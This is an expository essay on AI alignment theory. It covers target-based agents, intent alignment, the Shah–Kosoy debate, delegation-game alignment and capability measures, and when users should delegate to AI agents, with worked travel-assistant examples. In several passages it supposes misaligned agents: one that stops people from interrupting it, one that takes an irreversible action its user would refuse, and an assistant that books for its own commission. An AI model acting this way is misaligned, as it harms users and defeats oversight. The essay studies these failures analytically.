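A critic can object that a target is still bad if it is based on a bad measure. Suppose the assistant with 10 units of money has a target of 5 units for the hotel, with no mention of excursions. It can meet this target by spending 5 units on the hotel and wasting the other 5, which gives the user √5, or 2.24. That is worse than the 3.16 from an assistant that maximises spending on the hotel.

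Setting a target for both items isn't enough if the target applies only to averages. An assistant with a target of 5 units for each could toss a coin and spend all 10 on the hotel or all 10 on excursions. Both averages would be 5, but the user would get 3.16 every time instead of 4.47. Similarly, someone who asks for an average room temperature of 20 degrees doesn't want 0 degrees half the time and 40 the other half.

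Another objection is that even a modest goal can bring an agent into conflict with people. An agent that has to make a fixed number of paperclips doesn't need to turn the whole world into paperclips, but it may still have a reason to stop anyone who might interrupt it. The researchers on Heitzig's project accept this, and regard targets as possibly necessary for a safe agent but not sufficient. They would want a powerful system to refuse tasks that conflict with other people's goals. Perhaps a human jury would also have to approve its plans, and they expect such a jury to reject nearly all goals of maximising something.

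They choose among the acceptable plans using general safety criteria that don't depend on the task, rather than by chance alone, because harmful ways of meeting a target may not be rare. If 200 of 1,000 acceptable plans are harmful, an agent that picks at random does harm one time in five. Dima and colleagues describe one criterion called "disordering potential", which measures how unpredictable the agent could make the world from a given state if it malfunctioned or tried to. Another is how far the agent departs from a default policy, such as one learned by watching people do similar tasks.

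These criteria are proxies for safety, so an agent that optimised them fully might find their flaws too. Dima and colleagues recognise this and advise against letting any criterion fully determine the action. Their agent picks actions at random, giving higher probabilities to those that do better on a weighted mix of criteria. The proof that the agent meets its target holds whether or not the criteria are good, so it doesn't establish that the agent is safe.

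## How lack of skill and wrong aims add up for the user

A travel assistant that books a bad hotel may have been unable to find a better one, or it may have been pursuing the wrong goal, such as a proxy its designer chose badly. The user gets the same hotel either way, but the remedies differ. More training would help in the first case, but in the second it might only make the assistant better at pursuing the wrong goal. Guarantees that an agent does the best its skills allow assume that these two causes can be told apart, and researchers disagree about whether they can.

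### Alignment as a matter of motive

Christiano (2018), in *Clarifying “AI Alignment”*, calls an AI system aligned with its operator, H, if it "is trying to do what H wants it to do". Filan and Christiano (2021) discuss this idea as "intent alignment" in an interview. The definition concerns only the system's motives, not its knowledge or ability. Suppose an assistant goes to buy apples because it believes its user likes them, but the user prefers oranges. Christiano counts this assistant as aligned because it was trying to do what the user wanted.

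An aligned assistant would also try to ask questions when the user would want it to. It would weigh how much the choice of fruit matters, how sure it is of the user's preference and how annoying a question would be, and it might misjudge any of these. It could also overlook a side effect, or even build another AI system that isn't aligned.

Alignment in this sense is therefore a weaker condition than causing no avoidable loss. The assistant that wrongly put trip A's chance of success at 70 per cent was trying to serve its user and still left them 4.3 worse off. To avoid such losses, an agent needs sound beliefs and enough time to choose, as well as the right motive. The definition also covers an agent that serves its user only for pay, which might stop when somebody else pays more.

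Rohin Shah recommends dividing the problem of building useful AI into motivation and competence. The more traditional division is between defining the right behaviour and optimising for it. Shah worries that a slightly wrong definition can have terrible results under strong optimisation, as with the incomplete proxies. He expects a well-motivated system that lacks competence to make mostly small mistakes. Human behaviour is some evidence that good motivation is achievable, since one person can sincerely try to help another without being able to write down the other's goals or work out the best way to achieve them. Shah admits that his division is informal and that little research had used it.

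### Well-meant catastrophes

Vanessa Kosoy, whose learning agent relied on an adviser to avoid traps, objects that a well-meant mistake can be a sophisticated plan that is catastrophic for the user. In one of Kosoy's examples, an agent comes to believe it is probably in a simulation, where its user would approve some irreversible action. It takes the action, but it is in the real world, where the user would have refused.

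Shah grants that this is possible but would find it surprising, especially in a system trained to accept correction. If the agent can predict that its real user would refuse, it is hard to call the agent aligned. Kosoy answers that the agent's false belief may keep it from predicting the refusal, or that somebody may have manipulated the user into agreeing.

Kosoy also doubts that there is a clear line between being wrong about what the user wants and pursuing something unrelated. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a person's reward from their behaviour, and if its model of people is bad enough, it may infer an entirely wrong reward. It is unclear whether the resulting agent is still trying to do what the person wants. The same question arises for the assistant that could never suggest a quiet hotel because it assumed that every user loves either culture or nature. One can describe the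 same program as a helper with a false belief or as an agent whose goal leaves out rest.

A related objection is that the division treats urgent problems as matters of "competence". An assistant that means well might still offer its user something as addictive as a video game, or convince them with a very persuasive but wrong moral argument. Shah replies that a well-motivated system would easily see that it should help people understand their values and avoid irreversible actions in the meantime. But the system may be unable to tell which actions are irreversible in the relevant sense, since that depends on what the user cares about.

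Christiano has conceded that a definition shouldn't decide which problems are urgent, but he still finds it useful to have a name for this one. *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* calls the definition "extremely imprecise", because it is unclear what "trying" means for an AI system and even less clear what "what H wants" means. A system's motive can differ from the objective that shaped it. For example, evolution selected humans for reproductive fitness, but few people try to maximise it.

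Shah's argument is persuasive for ordinary mistakes, such as buying the wrong fruit. Kosoy's objection is harder to answer if the aim is a proof, because a theorem has to be about the agent's program or behaviour, and neither is enough to determine whether the agent was trying. A designer can avoid the question by comparing the agent's preferences with the user's, and then measuring how well the agent satisfies its own preferences.

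### Four measures in a delegation game

*Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) makes this comparison for several users at once. Each user hands all decisions to one agent, and the agents play a game with each other. Every outcome has a utility for each agent and a possibly different utility for each user.

The "individual alignment" of an agent with its user compares their two utility functions over all outcomes. Since the zero point and unit of a utility function are arbitrary, each function is first shifted and rescaled to a standard form. In the experiments, this means that its average is 0 and its length, the square root of the sum of its squares, is 1. Then

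individual alignment = 1 − ½ × (distance between the two standardised functions)

It is 1 if agent and user have the same preferences and 0 if they have opposite ones.

In the example of the assistant that earned a commission, attempts at trips A, B and C are worth 2, 6.3 and 4 to the user, and bring the assistant 0.6, 0.9 and 2 on average. After standardising, the user's values are −0.69, 0.72 and −0.03, and the assistant's are −0.54, −0.26 and 0.80. The distance between them is 1.29, so the alignment is about 0.35.

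"Individual capability" measures how well the agent does by its own utility function, given what the other agents do. It is 1 if the agent makes its best available choice and 0 if it makes its worst. The assistant has a capability of 1 if it books C, and 0.21 if it mistakenly books B. The user would prefer the mistake, which gives them 6.3 instead of 4. So when an agent is badly aligned, a lack of capability can partly make up for its wrong aim.

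Sourbut and colleagues considered measuring capability by counting an agent's strategies but decided against it, partly because fewer options can be an advantage in a game, as when a player who can't back down forces the opponent to back down. An assistant with one useless skill therefore has a capability of 1. In the terms of the travel assistant example, capability and alignment concern the avoidable loss, while the skill gap is already part of the game.

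The other two measures concern the agents as a group. Suppose two self-driving cars can each take the motorway, worth 6, or the coast road, worth 2. If both take the motorway, congestion lowers the value to 3 each, and if both take the coast road, it lowers the value to 0. Each car does better on the motorway whatever the other does, so two perfectly capable cars that fully share their passengers' preferences will both take it. The average value per car is then 3, although it would have been 4 if they had taken separate routes.

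"Collective alignment" measures how close each agent's preferences are to those of the group, and it limits how good any outcome can be for everyone. The ideal would be 6 for both cars, but they can't each have the motorway to themselves, so the best possible average is 4. "Collective capability" is the share of the possible gain from cooperating that the agents get. It is 0 if both cars take the motorway and 1 if they toss a coin to decide which one takes it.

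Each measure can take any value while the other three stay fixed. Even nearly perfect collective alignment doesn't ensure cooperation. In the Traveller's Dilemma, two travellers each name a price for lost luggage, both receive roughly the lower price, and whoever named it gets a small bonus. Their interests are almost the same, yet each gains by slightly undercutting the other, and the only equilibrium is for both to name the lowest price allowed.

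### A bound on the users' loss

The main theorem limits how far the users' average utility can fall below the best that any outcome of the game offers:

users' loss ≤ (4K/n) × Σ mᵢ(1 − IAᵢ) + r × [(w₀ − w_ε) + (1 − CC) × (w* − w₀)] + R

The sum covers the n users, where IAᵢ is the alignment of user i's agent and mᵢ is the length of that user's utility function before rescaling. K is a constant that depends on the distance measure and equals 1 for ordinary distance. The bracketed part is the agents' own loss. In it, w* is the agents' best possible average utility, w₀ is their average in the worst equilibrium of perfectly capable agents, w_ε is the worst average consistent with their actual capabilities, and CC is collective capability. The factor r converts agents' utility into users' utility, and R corrects for differences between users in this conversion.

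The proof replaces each user's standardised utility with that of their agent. This changes the value of any outcome by at most K times the distance between the two functions, which is 2K(1 − IAᵢ). The loss compares the best outcome with the actual one, so this error can occur twice, which explains the factor of 4. The remaining loss is in the agents' own utilities, and the definitions of the capabilities limit it.

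With one user and one agent, R disappears and cooperation doesn't matter. For the assistant that books C for the commission, the bound is 4 × 3.04 × 0.65, or about 7.9. The actual loss is 2.3, and no loss could exceed 4.3, the difference between the best and worst attempts, so the bound rules nothing out. To guarantee a loss below 1, alignment would have to exceed about 0.92. The theorem is more useful for showing which failures matter than for predicting how much a particular user will lose.

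Small errors can also do a lot of harm when several agents interact. Suppose two assistants each get 1 if both use one booking site and 0.0099 if both use another. If only one of them switches from the second site to the first, it gets 0.01, and an assistant that does nothing gets 0. When both use the second site, each gets 99 per cent of the most it could get by changing only its own choice, so each has a capability of 0.99. Yet together they achieve less than 1 per cent of what was possible. Sourbut and colleagues prove that such games exist however small the errors are, though in many games small mistakes do only limited harm.

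The correction R is needed because users can lose even when their agents are perfectly aligned, capable and cooperative. Suppose the second passenger's utilities are twice those of their car. The cars are indifferent about which of them gets the motorway, because their average utility is 4 either way. The passengers' average is 7 if the second car gets it and 5 if the first does. The passengers' utilities have no common scale, so someone has to decide how much one passenger's satisfaction counts against the other's.

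The result also assumes one agent per user, users who never act themselves, and a single round of play. Calculating the size of the bound requires knowing the utilities of all the players.

In simulations, Sourbut and colleagues varied one measure at a time while holding the others at 0.9, and at each step they generated 25 random games with about ten outcomes. The users' average welfare rose with each of the four measures. Individual alignment mattered more than the capabilities, which they attribute to how easy it is to coordinate in small games. In further tests with up to 1,000 outcomes and the other measures fixed at values from 0 to 1, the pattern held but the bounds became looser. They left out mixed strategies because no known method finds all the relevant ones in larger games. The games were random, so the results test the theory but don't show how common each failure is among real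 assistants.

In tests on 100 random games with between 10 and 10,000 outcomes, alignment was much easier than capability to estimate from samples of outcomes. Two utility functions can be compared on whatever outcomes are in the sample, but judging capability requires knowing what else the agent could have achieved, and an agent that always acts the same way may never reveal that. Since an agent's record may not show whether it makes the best of its skills, there is a practical reason to want a proof that it does.

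### Trusting an agent with every decision

A user who knows an agent's faults still has to decide whether to use it. Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, study this decision in three stages. (An agent's own decision to hand a task to a person is the reverse problem.)

In the first stage, the user and the agent want the same things and face the same choices but have different beliefs. Suppose the user thinks rain and sunshine are equally likely and must bet 1 on one of them. The agent gives rain a probability of 80 per cent on days that turn out rainy, and sunshine 90 per cent on days that turn out sunny. The agent always bets on the right outcome, so delegating is worth 1 to the user, while the user's own bets are worth 0 on average.

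For delegation to be at least as good in every possible decision, the user must "totally trust" the agent. Whenever the user learns that the agent expects some quantity to be at least t, the user must then expect at least t too:

E_user[X | E_agent(X) ≥ t] ≥ t, for every quantity X and every number t

Kevin Dorst and colleagues proved in 2021 that this condition is necessary and sufficient. Overconfident agents, such as the language models that overestimated their own chances of success, fail it.

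In the second stage, the agent may also have different values from the user. Herrmann and colleagues prove that a user can rationally hand over every decision only if the agent shares every preference between acts that the user would have after learning the agent's beliefs and values.

The proof turns any disagreement between the user and the agent into a decision the user shouldn't delegate. Suppose that, in the situations where the agent has certain beliefs and values, the user would prefer act *a* but the agent would choose *b*. The proof then constructs two new acts that match *a* and *b* in those situations and are identical to each other everywhere else. The agent would choose the one that matches *b*, and nothing elsewhere could make up for the loss. The proof requires that such combined acts are available and that the agent knows its own beliefs and values. It also requires a premise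 about how the agent breaks ties, which rules out lucky choices when the agent is indifferent.

So near-perfect agreement is needed because the agent makes a wide range of decisions, and a user who delegates fewer of them can accept more disagreement. Suppose a ticket pays 1 if it rains, and an agent gives rain a probability of 60 per cent on every rainy day and 40 per cent on every dry one. A user who knows the agent is this underconfident would buy at a price of 0.9 after hearing "60 per cent", because the agent only says that on rainy days, but the agent itself never buys at that price. Yet at any price, letting the agent decide is at least as good for the user as deciding without its information.

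### When the agent has access to different choices

The third stage adds "reach", meaning the options and situations open to the agent. An assistant that can negotiate directly with airlines may get fares its user could never get, but it may also get into disputes the user would never have faced. The user therefore has to compare their own decisions on their own problems with the agent's decisions on the agent's problems.

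A user has to weigh an agent's knowledge against its bias. In one example, a box holds −5, 3 or 8 with equal probability, and Alice can open it or leave it for 0. Always opening it gives her an average of 2. Bob learns one amount that isn't in the box, but his own payoff from opening it is Alice's plus 4 or minus 3, with equal probability. If he used his knowledge purely for her benefit, she would average 2.33. With his bias, she averages 1.92. His knowledge adds 0.33 to her average and his bias takes away 0.42, so she should decide for herself.

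In another example, Alice and Bob have the same beliefs and values, but she can choose among three boxes and he among five. Each faces one of their boxes at random and opens it if its average content isn't negative. Alice averages 0.67. Bob averages 1.9 because his two extra boxes never contain a loss, so Alice gains by letting him choose even if he charges a fee of 1.

Herrmann and colleagues compare such cases with a score, where lower is better:

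score = (cost of wrong decisions) − (gain from accepting winning gambles)

A missed gain counts as a cost of a wrong decision. The scores are −0.11 for Alice and −1.57 for Bob, and lower is better, so the score favours Bob too. But it doesn't always agree with the average payoff. Suppose Alice always faces a box that holds 1, while half of Bob's boxes hold 3 and the other half are equally likely to hold −10 or 4. Bob is right to leave the risky boxes closed, and he averages 1.5 against Alice's 1. But the score counts the 4s he misses as a cost, so his score is −0.5 and hers is −1, and the rule would have Alice keep the worse problem.

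The problem also affects one of the paper's own conclusions. A box holds −400, 25, 100 or 225, and Alice would leave it closed. Bob again learns one amount that isn't in it, but he treats a loss of 400 as only four times as bad as a loss of 25. Herrmann and colleagues conclude that Alice should pay him 50 and delegate. Averaged over the 12 possible cases they list, however, she would lose about 2.1, even if she paid only when he opened the box. Comparing average payoffs directly avoids these errors, and the main point about reach still holds, because a biased agent with better options can be the better choice.

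They also suggest that a user could learn whom to trust by sometimes delegating and sometimes not. In preliminary simulations, this usually led to the better choice. They acknowledge that this approach is less suitable when the stakes are high, since a single bad delegation may do permanent harm.

### A faithful agent and a capable one

Suppose a user has a task worth 10 and can choose between two agents. The faithful agent does its best for the user but succeeds half the time, so it gives the user 0.5 × 10 = 5 on average. The biased agent succeeds 90% of the time but keeps 2 of the 10 for itself, so it gives the user 0.9 × 8 = 7.2 on average.

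| Agent | Value to the user | Skill gap | Avoidable loss | Total shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Biased | 7.2 | 1 | 1.8 | 2.8 |

The user does better with the biased agent, even though only the faithful agent is guaranteed to do the best its skills allow. The faithful agent would have to succeed 72 per cent of the time to match the biased one. Alternatively, the biased agent could keep up to about 4.4 before the user should switch to the faithful one.

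Now suppose the biased agent's wider reach leads to a loss of 20 in 10 per cent of cases. Its value falls to 0.9 × 7.2 − 0.1 × 20 = 4.48, and the faithful agent becomes the better choice. The two are equally good if the loss occurs in about 8 per cent of cases, so a user who can't tell whether it occurs in 5 or 10 per cent doesn't know which agent to use.

A guarantee relative to skill would limit only the avoidable loss. Ending the bias of the agent without the wider reach would be worth 1.8 to the user. Now suppose an agent with the wider reach and the same skills could recognise the harmful cases and do nothing in them. If it also kept nothing for itself, it would give the user 0.9 × 9 = 8.1, or 3.62 more than the biased agent with that reach. So a guarantee can be worth more for an agent with a wide reach, if the guarantee's conditions still hold in the unusual situations that this reach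 creates.

The user also needs to know what would happen without any agent. If they could do the task themselves for a net value of 6, they should decline the faithful agent's help, even if it is proven to do its best.
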